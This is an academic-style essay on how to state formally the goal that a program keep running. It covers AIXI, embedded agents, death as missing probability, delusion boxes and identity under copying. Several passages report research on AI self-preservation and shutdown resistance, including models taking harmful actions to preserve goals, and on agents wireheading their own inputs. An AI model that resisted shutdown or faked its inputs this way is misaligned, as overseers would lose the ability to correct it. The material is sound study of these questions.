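# What it means for an AI program to keep running: defining a goal about the physical world, and the uncertainty that remains

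## The goal of keeping a program running, and the terms needed to state it

Designers of artificial agents usually express a goal as a rule that scores outcomes. Some rules score what reaches the agent's own sensors, such as a reward signal. Others score the state of the physical world, such as the temperature of a room or the amount of some material in it. The goal of keeping a particular computer program running is of the second kind. Engineers keep programs running every day, but the goal is hard to state exactly because a program is an abstract object and the goal concerns a piece of the physical world.

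Take a program, P, which at present runs on one server, and an agent whose task is to make P run until a fixed date, T. A natural first attempt at the goal is a single line:

U = 1 if P is running at every moment until T, and U = 0 otherwise.

A person who maintains servers would understand this line, but it leaves undefined four things that an agent needs in order to compute U from its own model of the world.

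- Which program P is. The server holds a file of source code, a compiled file that a compiler made from it, and a live process with its own contents in memory. An engineer who installs a patch changes some of these and may leave others alone, and the line does not settle whether P survives the patch.
- What counts as running. An ordinary server switches its processor between P and other work many times a second. On a strict reading P is not running at every moment even now, and U is 0 whatever the agent does.
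- Where to look for P in the agent's picture of the world. An agent that learns this picture for itself may store it as millions of numbers, none of them with the label "P".
- Which world the line is about. The agent knows the server only through its inputs, say a status page. A forged status page could produce the same inputs, and so could a good simulation of the server.

### Utility functions, world-models and ontologies

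An agent, in the sense that matters here, is anything that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. U is a utility function: a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, whose expected value the agent maximises. (A loss function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The expected value is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Since U takes only the values 0 and 1, its expected value for an action *a* is just a probability:

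$$E[U \mid a] = \Pr(\text{P runs at every moment until } T \mid a)$$

To estimate that probability, the agent needs a world-model, which is a representation of how the world works and what state it is in. The agent uses this model to predict the results of its actions. It will rarely be certain which world-model is right, so it assigns probabilities to several candidates, called hypotheses. A hypothesis's prior probability is its probability before the agent observes the evidence. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to raise or lower that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

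As an invented example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that the server's power supply is sound and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it is failing. A voltage alarm sounds, which has probability 0.05 with a sound supply and 0.6 with a failing one. The probability that the supply is failing rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. If P would last until T with probability 0.95 on a sound supply and 0.10 on a failing one, leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.31. The agent could instead start the same code on a healthy second server and switch off the old one without any gap, and the new process would have a 0.95 chance of lasting until T. This option has an expected utility of 0.95 if the new process is P, and 0 if it is only a copy of P. Voltage readings can't settle which value is right, because they are evidence about the power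 supply, and the answer depends on how P is defined.

A world-model also has an ontology, meaning the kinds of objects, states and relations that appear in it. A systems engineer's ontology contains servers, files and processes. A physicist's contains fields and particles, but no item called P. The definition of U relies on the engineer's ontology. An agent that learns its own ontology might end up with either of these, or with one that no person has words for.

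AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines hypotheses, prior probabilities and planning in a single formula. At each step the agent sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. At step *k*, with *m* as the last step, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, M(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

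Each *q* is a program for a universal computer *M* and represents one hypothesis about the environment. The sum on the right covers every program whose outputs match the inputs, and gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The alternating maxima and sums compute a plan up to the last step by taking the best action at each point and averaging over the inputs that might follow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as "more a theory or formal definition" than an algorithm. The square bracket matters for the goal about P because it adds up the rewards AIXI receives,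 and no term in the formula refers to a server.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that the theory places it outside its environment, connected only by inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, the paper's other character, is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on. She has no clean boundary of inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

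Any real agent with the goal about P is in Emmy's position. If the agent runs on the same server as P, its planning uses memory and heats the processor, so planning alone could crash P, even if the agent sends no output. A Cartesian world-model cannot represent this effect. If P is the agent's own program, the goal is about something that a Cartesian model leaves out of the world altogether. Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, describes this as an open problem: the leading models of induction do not let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world. Genewein and colleagues point out a further technical obstacle for AIXI. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses contains it.

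An agent smaller than its world also cannot model every transistor, so it has to work with coarse descriptions and be able to identify P in them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of AIXI to embedded agents. It replaces environments with "universes" that contain the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its inputs. This addresses the agent's absence from its own hypotheses. It helps much less with stating the goal that P keep running, because these agents still predict a stream of inputs and actions, and "P is running" is not a statement about inputs or actions.

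### Survival as a final goal and as a means

An agent has survival as a final goal if it values survival for its own sake, and as an instrumental goal if survival merely helps with something else. Most writing on AI systems that resist shutdown concerns survival as an instrumental goal, unlike the example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Nick Bostrom argued more generally that agents that don't value their survival for its own sake would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it to some degree as a means.

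Researchers dispute how strong this tendency is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines an argument by Turner and colleagues, who represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. They argue that agents that pursue their goals optimally tend, on average over many possible goals, to avoid such a state because it closes off their options. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's reply that randomly selected desires only bias agents towards some choices, and that we should not consider an agent more likely than not to choose what promotes its own survival.

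Experiments have not settled why some recent AI agents resist shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes this resistance to ordinary pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. That may well be right, but the evidence is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a study by Lynch and colleagues, who put 16 major models through acute crisis scenarios in which a harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. Results from such scenarios cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the set-up.

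An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a case in which people want an agent to shut down, and the agent earns some reward for each step towards shutting down. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep earning that reward.

This distinction determines whether survival has to be defined. The coffee-fetching agent doesn't need a definition, because its utility function scores the outcome just as highly if a patched version of the agent or a different robot delivers the coffee. An agent whose final goal is that P keeps running does need one, because its score depends on whether what is running still counts as P.

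### The "alive" variable

Much recent formal work on survival takes that ruling as given, in the form of a variable. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, sets out to tell agents with a final goal of continuing apart from agents for which continuing is a means. An agent with the final goal follows the policy that maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

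where the indicator is 1 if the agent is alive at time *t* and 0 if it is not, and γ is a discount factor that makes later moments count for less. For the other kind of agent, an ordinary reward takes the place of the indicator. This is close to the goal about P, except that it pays for each moment alive, whereas U demands an unbroken run.

Altman does not define "alive", and the experiments do not require a definition. The main ones take place on a 10-by-10 grid with a goal cell and a shutdown trap. Each step yields seven numbers, including an "alive flag", which the survival-seeking agents maximise and the detector uses as an input. With 30 trajectories for each kind of agent, the detector separated the two kinds perfectly. It failed when Altman moved it to a one-dimensional corridor without retraining, and it misclassified 40 to 75 per cent of the agents that mimicked the survival-seeking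 ones. In a gridworld, the programmer writes the rule that sets the flag. Such a rule is still missing for a physical server, and even a flawless detector would not supply it.

Other formalisms make the same assumption under different names. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), use a variable S that "indicates whether the AI system (and any subagents) has shut down". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a binary shutdown variable to every act. The agents in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) have preferences only between histories of the same length, which presupposes a fact about when a history ends. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a function that assigns each state and action a continuation value between 0 and 1. In *Emergent Risk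 Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), the agent stops when a budget runs out.

The assumption is mostly harmless for the purposes of these papers. Someone studying an agent's incentives around an off-switch can use the switch to define "off". But the choice of representation can determine the result. Some theorists design agents that try to keep their future as varied as possible. These agents avoid death because it is modeled as a state in which nothing varies any more, with zero entropy from then on. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects that physical death is a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, and so a state of much higher entropy. Under that description, these agents should be drawn to death unless they already have some way of telling themselves apart from their surroundings.

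After defining which states count as death, the designer must still choose a penalty for them. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), death is any state with zero energy. A penalty of 0 makes death exactly as preferred as any other state, and a penalty of about 1,382 is needed to match the one-in-a-million preference that the same model assigns to death elsewhere.

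*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) comes closer to a physical description. It defines a terminal state as one in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function. The state is terminal only from the agent's standpoint, since someone outside may repair the system. This qualification matters a lot for P. If the server crashes and an engineer restarts it an hour later, P could do nothing about the crash, but everyone else would call it an hour-long outage.

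### Where the question arose

The general problem of stating a goal for an agent that learns its own world-model goes back at least to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). A programmer who assigns utilities by hand needs an ontology they can understand, but a capable agent may replace that ontology with a better one. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function by matching the states of the two models, a method he presented as ad hoc.

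MIRI included the problem in its research agenda under the heading "realistic world-models". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) asks which possible realities an agent should consider, what probability distribution should cover them, and how a given world-model yields a score. Its test case is an agent that must produce diamond, which its programmers specify as an atomic structure. The agent's hypotheses are Turing machines, so someone has to specify where in a Turing machine the atoms are represented. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. In January 2015, MIRI published a longer treatment, Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (*New report*, 2015). It considers an agent inside a world larger than itself, which must infer from its senses a universe that computes it and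 learn to achieve complex goals there.

P is in one respect a harder case than diamond. Very different machines can run the same program, so no particular material or arrangement of matter defines P. A goal about diamond at least starts in physical terms, because a chemist can specify diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms.

De Blanc also considered avoiding the problem by defining the utility function only on the agent's percepts, as AIXI does. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent changes its ontology, so the goal keeps its meaning. He found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effect on the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that effect, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it.

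## Defining survival by the agent's own inputs

The simplest definition of survival is that an agent survives as long as it keeps receiving inputs. De Blanc's fallback, a utility function defined only on percepts, leads to this definition. It only works if P is the agent's own program, because the agent could keep receiving inputs after some other program ended.

### Death as missing probability

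Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formal definition for AIXI. They start from a technical feature of AIXI's hypotheses. The probabilities that an ordinary distribution gives to the possible next inputs add up to 1. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, though, and some programs fall silent, for instance because they enter a loop and never output another symbol. No algorithm can pick out all the silent ones in advance, so AIXI has to admit hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Such a defective distribution is called a semimeasure. It gives each string *x* a number ν(*x*), the probability that the sequence of inputs begins with *x*, and it satisfies

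$$\nu(x) \geq \sum_{y} \nu(xy)$$

where *y* ranges over the possible next symbols. In a proper probability measure the two sides are equal.

Suppose the agent has the history *h* and takes action *a*. The missing probability at that step is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

where *e* ranges over the percepts (an observation together with a reward) that could follow. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. Their reason is that an agent in this theory is just a function from histories to actions, and each history it acts on must end in a percept. If no percept arrives, the function has nothing to work on and the interaction halts. The definition is also very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

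The goal about P now has a formula. If the loss *L* is the same at every step, the agent's chance of receiving *n* inputs without a break is (1 − *L*)ⁿ. With a loss of 1% per step, its chance of lasting 100 steps is about 0.37.

Programmers more often represent death as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to representing death as missing probability, for an agent that maximises expected reward, provided that the death state gives a reward of 0. They take any environment with missing probability and add a death percept, which has exactly the missing probability, gives a reward of 0, and repeats forever once it has appeared. The probabilities now add up to 1. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, and the death percept adds only zeros to this sum, so each policy keeps its value. An agent can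 therefore take its own death into account without explicitly representing it, and such an agent acts as if death were worth 0, a value that no designer chose.

### The sign of the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With semimeasures this can fail, because the constant changes the rewards for staying alive while the reward for death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues show this for an agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or more, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

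Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small "perilous" environment that makes the effect easy to compute. Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a chance of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step *t* count with weight 2 to the power of minus *t*. The two constant policies then have the values

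$$V(\text{always 1}) = \sum_{t \ge 1} 2^{-t} \cdot 1 = 1 \qquad V(\text{always 2}) = \sum_{t \ge 1} 2^{-t} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the safe policy is better. Now subtract 3 from every reward, so that action 1 pays −2 and action 2 pays −1. The safe policy falls to −2, while the dangerous one comes to −1/3 and is now the better of the two. Without the risk of an early end, always taking action 2 would be worth −1, so with negative rewards the risk of death makes the policy more attractive.

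For the goal about P, a designer who wants the program to keep itself running can therefore give it a reward of 1 for every input. A reward of −1 for every input gives it the opposite goal. The designer could also add an explicit death state and choose its reward, which would then shift along with the others.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent with such rewards would have a motive to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, which might be before it became dangerous. They grant that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that it would be hard to give the agent a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

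### Survival as evidence

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death from experience, and all of that experience comes from steps it survived. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to a safe environment and to one with a 10% risk of death per step, and the two are otherwise alike. Surviving 20 steps has probability 1 in the safe environment and 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, in the risky one. By Bayes' rule,

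$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{20 steps survived}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.9^{20}} \approx 0.89$$

The agent's estimate of its risk on the next step has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%. If the environment is the risky one, the true risk is still 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for AIXI. For any risky environment, they construct a safe twin by rescaling the probabilities of the percepts at each step so that they add up to 1. While the agent lives, the probability of the risky environment relative to its twin never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step that carried some risk. Only the agent's death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero in the limit for the actions it takes, whatever the true risk. But at a constant risk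 of 10% per step, only about one agent in 38,000 reaches step 100.

A well-known objection says we can't draw any comfort from having survived. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, which argues against the objection, gives its popular form as the claim that we can't treat having come through the Cold War without a nuclear war as evidence, because we could only find ourselves in a world that came through. Thomas, who disputes the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, traces the scholarly version to Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, who called the histories that nobody survives to observe the "anthropic shadow". They held that the historical record leads us to underestimate the chances of events that might kill everyone. They said we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

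The inference is sound for the agent in the example. If 1,000 such agents start in safe environments and 1,000 in risky ones, then after 20 steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still running. Of these 1,122 survivors, 89% are in safe environments, so a survivor who assigns 89% probability to being in one is well calibrated. According to the objection, the agent should treat its survival as given before it weighs the evidence, which would leave its estimate at 50%. But this agent had its prior before step 1, when its survival was still in doubt. An engineer who watched the server from outside and found the process alive after 20 steps would also reach 0.89. Unlike the agent, the engineer could also have found the process dead, and would then have known that the environment was risky.

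*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains a toy model that seems to point the other way, but it takes the risk as fixed and calculates how often survivors will find a catastrophe in their records. The agent doesn't know the risk, and its survival is more likely if the risk is low. In the model, a catastrophe has probability *P*, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that contain humans, the share with the catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*) by Bayes' rule. With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, this is about 9%, so people who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it.

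The more serious worry about AIXI concerns its prior. The safe twin of a server with a failing power supply is a world in which the supply misbehaves in all the same ways but never stops the agent. An engineer would hardly take this possibility seriously, but AIXI has to give it some weight, because the twin is computable whenever the original is and AIXI weighs hypotheses only by their length. Even so, if the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the twin, an agent with a 10% risk of being stopped at each step must survive 66 steps before the twin becomes more likely than the original, and only about one agent in 1,000 lasts that long. Wrongly favoring the twin is therefore about as rare as the prior odds imply, but an agent that did so would see less and less reason to buy a backup supply.

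AIXI can also keep believing in dangers that it avoids. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience gives it no evidence against the cliff being deadly. It becomes certain that it will go on living, but it need not conclude that it would survive a fall.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death. Wyeth and Hutter question that interpretation and say they know of no strong arguments that missing probability and death tend to coincide. AIXI includes defective hypotheses because no algorithm can filter them out. When one of them stops producing output, it may be predicting the end of the inputs, or it may have failed to predict anything. If a candidate model of the server gets stuck in a loop at step 500,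 that is poor evidence that the power will fail then.

Their alternative is to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability among the possible continuations differently. They get a single value from this set with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value which, for these semimeasures, equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The result is then the same as under the death reading, so the standard AIXI agent's behaviour fits both readings.

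In other cases the agent's behaviour depends on how silence is interpreted. In the perilous environment the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst that can follow the silence is a reward of 1 at every later step. On that assumption, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which beats the safe policy's 1. An agent therefore takes the risk if it treats silence as ignorance and plays safe if it treats silence as death, even with the same hypotheses and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They mention another option, Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This removes the missing probability, which is the only thing in the model that represents death.

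Even if the loss of its inputs is interpreted as death, the agent has to connect that loss with events on the server. AIXI is a Cartesian agent, so none of its hypotheses represents its own calculation as a process on the server. It could learn that voltage alarms come before crashes of other machines, but it has no direct evidence that its own inputs would stop too, since it has never seen them stop.

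### The delusion box

An input can also arrive without carrying any information about the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) considered agents that can write their own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box is a function that turns the environment's observation into the one the agent receives. It starts by passing everything through unaltered, but the agent sends the function's program as part of its action, so it can change the box at any step. They support most of their claims with informal arguments rather than theorems.

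A reward-seeking agent gets its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that it has a box. Let *p* be the probability it gives to having one, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is then worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

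$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

which is 0.67 for *r* = 0.5 and 0.91 for *r* = 0.9. An agent that already does well may hold out until it is more confident.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One has a goal defined on its observations and can write observations that satisfy it. The other scores a point for each correct prediction and can give itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent, at least in the optimal case, will not use the box consistently. It seeks inputs that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible, and it learns nothing about the environment behind the box from inputs it wrote itself.

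Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. They define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step at which its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. The box can't help this agent, because the box alters the agent's other inputs but not its code. The agent also needs accurate information about threats to its code, so it will normally leave the box alone, except in an environment that attacks agents that don't use it.

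Mortality also changes how the reward-seeking agent behaves. Ring and Orseau take a simplified case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The box supplies the full reward as long as the original code is in place, so the agent only has to protect its code. The optimal reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent, even though it values survival only as a means to reward. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it must stay intelligent to learn. But it doesn't become a pure survival agent, since staying intelligent doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything new.

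An agent that scores 1 for every input it receives has no use for the delusion box either, but only because it scores a blank input as highly as a true one. It would score perfectly even if a machine sent it zeros forever. Ring and Orseau's survival agent avoids this because its utility depends on the code itself. On a real server, though, an agent would learn about its code by reading a file or a region of memory, and something could falsify that input too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours utility functions defined on the agent's model of its environment, and warns that an agent with a bad model might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

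### Agents that the environment computes

Ring and Orseau's mortal agent still has one unrealistic privilege. Its code is stored in the environment, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment executes it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this machine. Their agent is a string of bits in the environment's own memory, and the ordinary workings of the environment carry out its computations. They compare the environment to a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent, although the machine uses that tape like any other. The best agent is the initial program that solves

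$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1) \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the initial program, which may be at most *l* bits long, and π with a later index is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains at that time. The distribution ρ describes how the environment develops, *u* is the utility function, and γ gives the weight of each moment. Actions and observations do not appear as separate terms. The only free choice is the programmers' choice of π₁, and Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

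This equation can express a survival goal without reference to inputs. Orseau and Ring's example uses a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and some pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program maximises the expected number of steps the heart lasts and, if it is large enough, may have to detect and avoid gliders.

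This comes much closer to the goal about P, because the utility function depends directly on the state of the world. But a pattern can last without anything running. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells stays the same forever if nothing hits it, and a heart of that kind could outlast every other part of the agent. Similarly, the file containing P's code can stay on a server's disk for years after the process has stopped. A utility function for P would have to score a process instead of a fixed pattern, and the framework leaves the designer to choose that function. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly blur once the automaton starts. Their questions for future work include what part of the computation defines an agent's identity and what it means for an agent to live and to die.

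*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which an agent of this kind has inputs in the usual sense. The paper is about continual learning, but it also represents the agent as an automaton inside a universal environment, such as the Game of Life. There, the next state of any group of cells depends only on the group itself and the cells around it. If the surrounding cells that affect the agent's internal state are exactly its input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy that receives observations from an environment. An agent on a real server doesn't meet this condition, because heat and power cuts, the events most likely to stop it running, change its internal state without passing through its input channel.

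### Can AIXI learn about a world that contains it?

Space-time embedding drops most of AIXI's structure. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that space-time embedding is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. They examine a smaller change, which they call joint AIXI. Standard AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as free choices. Joint AIXI uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent can consider the possibility that one set of laws produces both.

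Joint AIXI, like standard AIXI, is too complex for any of its own hypotheses to represent, but it also has to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the action sequence, so they consider the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen it. They test the agent's predictor on a trivial environment that copies each action, a 0 or a 1, back to the agent as its reward. They prove that for some sequence of actions the predictor never settles on this rule, even though the pattern would be obvious to a person. Standard AIXI avoids this problem because it gives the copying rule a fixed prior weight that doesn't depend on the actions.

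Solomonoff normalisation repairs part of the failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that after normalisation the predictor learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem, and they think it unlikely. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI fails in practice, since the agent might never choose the sequences that mislead its predictor. But normalisation removes the missing probability that represents death when survival is defined by inputs, so an agent that needs normalisation to learn must represent death another way, such as with an explicit death state.

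Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed, more favourably. It adds a special kind of oracle to the hypotheses, which lets them describe agents as complex as reflective AIXI itself. The agent can then predict its own behaviour, and the problems of joint AIXI disappear. However, reflective AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, so it can't represent an agent that fails because its server is overloaded.

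### Pauses, copies and false inputs

Suppose an operator suspends P for a week and then resumes it. AIXI's theory counts time in percepts, so the first input after the week is the next one in the history, and the history has no gap unless the inputs include a clock. The agent survived by the definition based on inputs, yet U is 0 because P was not running at every moment. A similar gap also counts against Ring and Orseau's survival agent. In one of their environments, a certain action causes the agent's code to be deleted for one step and restored at the next. The agent scores 0 for the missing step, and once it gives this environment enough weight, it never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. Whether a pause should count against survival depends on how P is defined, and the inputs are the same either way.

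Copies raise a similar difficulty. If the agent starts its code on a second server with the same memory and inputs, the two processes have identical histories. If the first server then fails, inputs keep arriving at the second. The loss L, the probability that the agent's next input fails to arrive, is 0 if the second server's inputs count as the same agent's and 1 if they don't.

The effect of false inputs depends on which program the agent is trying to keep running. If P is the agent's own program, it still counts as alive under this definition when its voltage readings are forged, though the forged readings may lead the agent to ignore a failing power supply. If P is another program that the agent is supposed to protect, the agent's only information about P comes from a status page, and a delusion box that writes "running" on that page forever would satisfy a goal defined on it. A program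 that stops taking inputs, such as a long calculation that reads its data once and then works for a month, would count as dead as soon as it finished reading.

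## Which program is meant: copies, pauses and changes

An agent's inputs don't determine whether a suspended or copied process is still P, so the goal needs a separate rule for which program counts as P, and there are at least four candidates for that rule.

Under the code criterion, a program is P if its code matches P's bit for bit. For a language model, the counterpart of the code is mainly the weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, which a much smaller program uses to turn text into further text. The criterion is easy to apply because any computer can compare two files, but the result depends on which file the designer picks. If the designer picks the source code, P ends when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, whereas if the designer picks the compiled file, P ends when an engineer recompiles the program for a new processor.

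Under the function criterion, a program is P if it gives the same output as P for every possible input. Its comments, processor and speed no longer matter, so a version that takes a century over each answer still counts as P.

The process criterion identifies P with one particular run, a chain of states in which each state causes the next. Philosophers have long argued about a similar criterion for people. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* discusses a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If a person is a particular physical process, the traveller dies. Derek Parfit held that what matters is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, whatever causes it. The corresponding question for P is whether a saved file can carry a process from one server to another, which a looser version of the process criterion allows but a strict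 version does not.

Under the descent criterion, P is whatever the present program becomes through changes that an authorised person approved. Companies treat their software this way when they keep a product's name through thousands of patches. The criterion doesn't limit how far the program can drift. It also needs a definition of approval that an agent can't meet by forging a signature or approving its own changes.

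The table applies these criteria to six cases. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state. Compression here means storing the weights with less precision, and fine-tuning is further training on new examples. Each cell covers only whether the thing is P, not whether it is running.

| Case | Same code or weights | Same input-output function | Same causal process | Descent by approved changes |
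|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights that nobody runs | Yes | Yes, though nothing computes it | No, there is no process | Yes, nothing has changed |
| Restored checkpoint | Yes, if the code is unchanged since the save | Yes, on the same condition | Only if a file can carry a process across a gap | Yes, if someone approved the restoration |
| Two simultaneous copies | Both | Both | Only the original, on the strict version | Both, if someone approved the copying |
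| Compressed version | No | Usually only roughly | No | Yes, if approved |
| Fine-tuned version | No | Almost never | Usually not, because it starts as a new process | Yes, if approved |
| Rewrite in another language | No | Yes, if the rewrite is correct | No | Yes, if approved |

The stored weights are P under three of the four criteria although nothing is running, so the goal has to require that something is P and that it runs. The criteria also give different results when P is moved to a healthy server in the power-supply example. The new process is P under the code and function criteria, but only a copy under the strict process criterion. It is P under the descent criterion only if someone approved the move.

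Descent can also branch. If two teams separately fine-tune P with approval, both results descend from P and so count as P, although neither descends from the other and they may have little in common.

An agent's description of itself is weak evidence about whether it is still the same program. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) separates three layers of identity: implementation details such as memory slots, commitments that constrain behaviour such as active goals, and what the agent writes about itself, such as "I am FinanceBot". If an engineer replaced FinanceBot's weights and goals but left the name in its prompt, it would still write "I am FinanceBot".

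### Checking whether two programs compute the same function

No general procedure can apply the function criterion, though it looks like the natural choice for a designer who cares about what P does. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Computes the same function as P" is such a property.

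The reason is that a general checker would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Suppose the checker exists, and P gives an answer for at least one input. Take any program M and any input *w*, and build a new program Q that works as follows:

1. Q receives an input *x* and puts it aside.
2. Q runs M on *w* and throws away the result.
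3. Q runs P on *x* and returns P's answer.

Q computes the same function as P if M finishes on *w*, and never produces an output if M doesn't. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on P and Q to determine whether M finishes on *w*, for any M and *w*.

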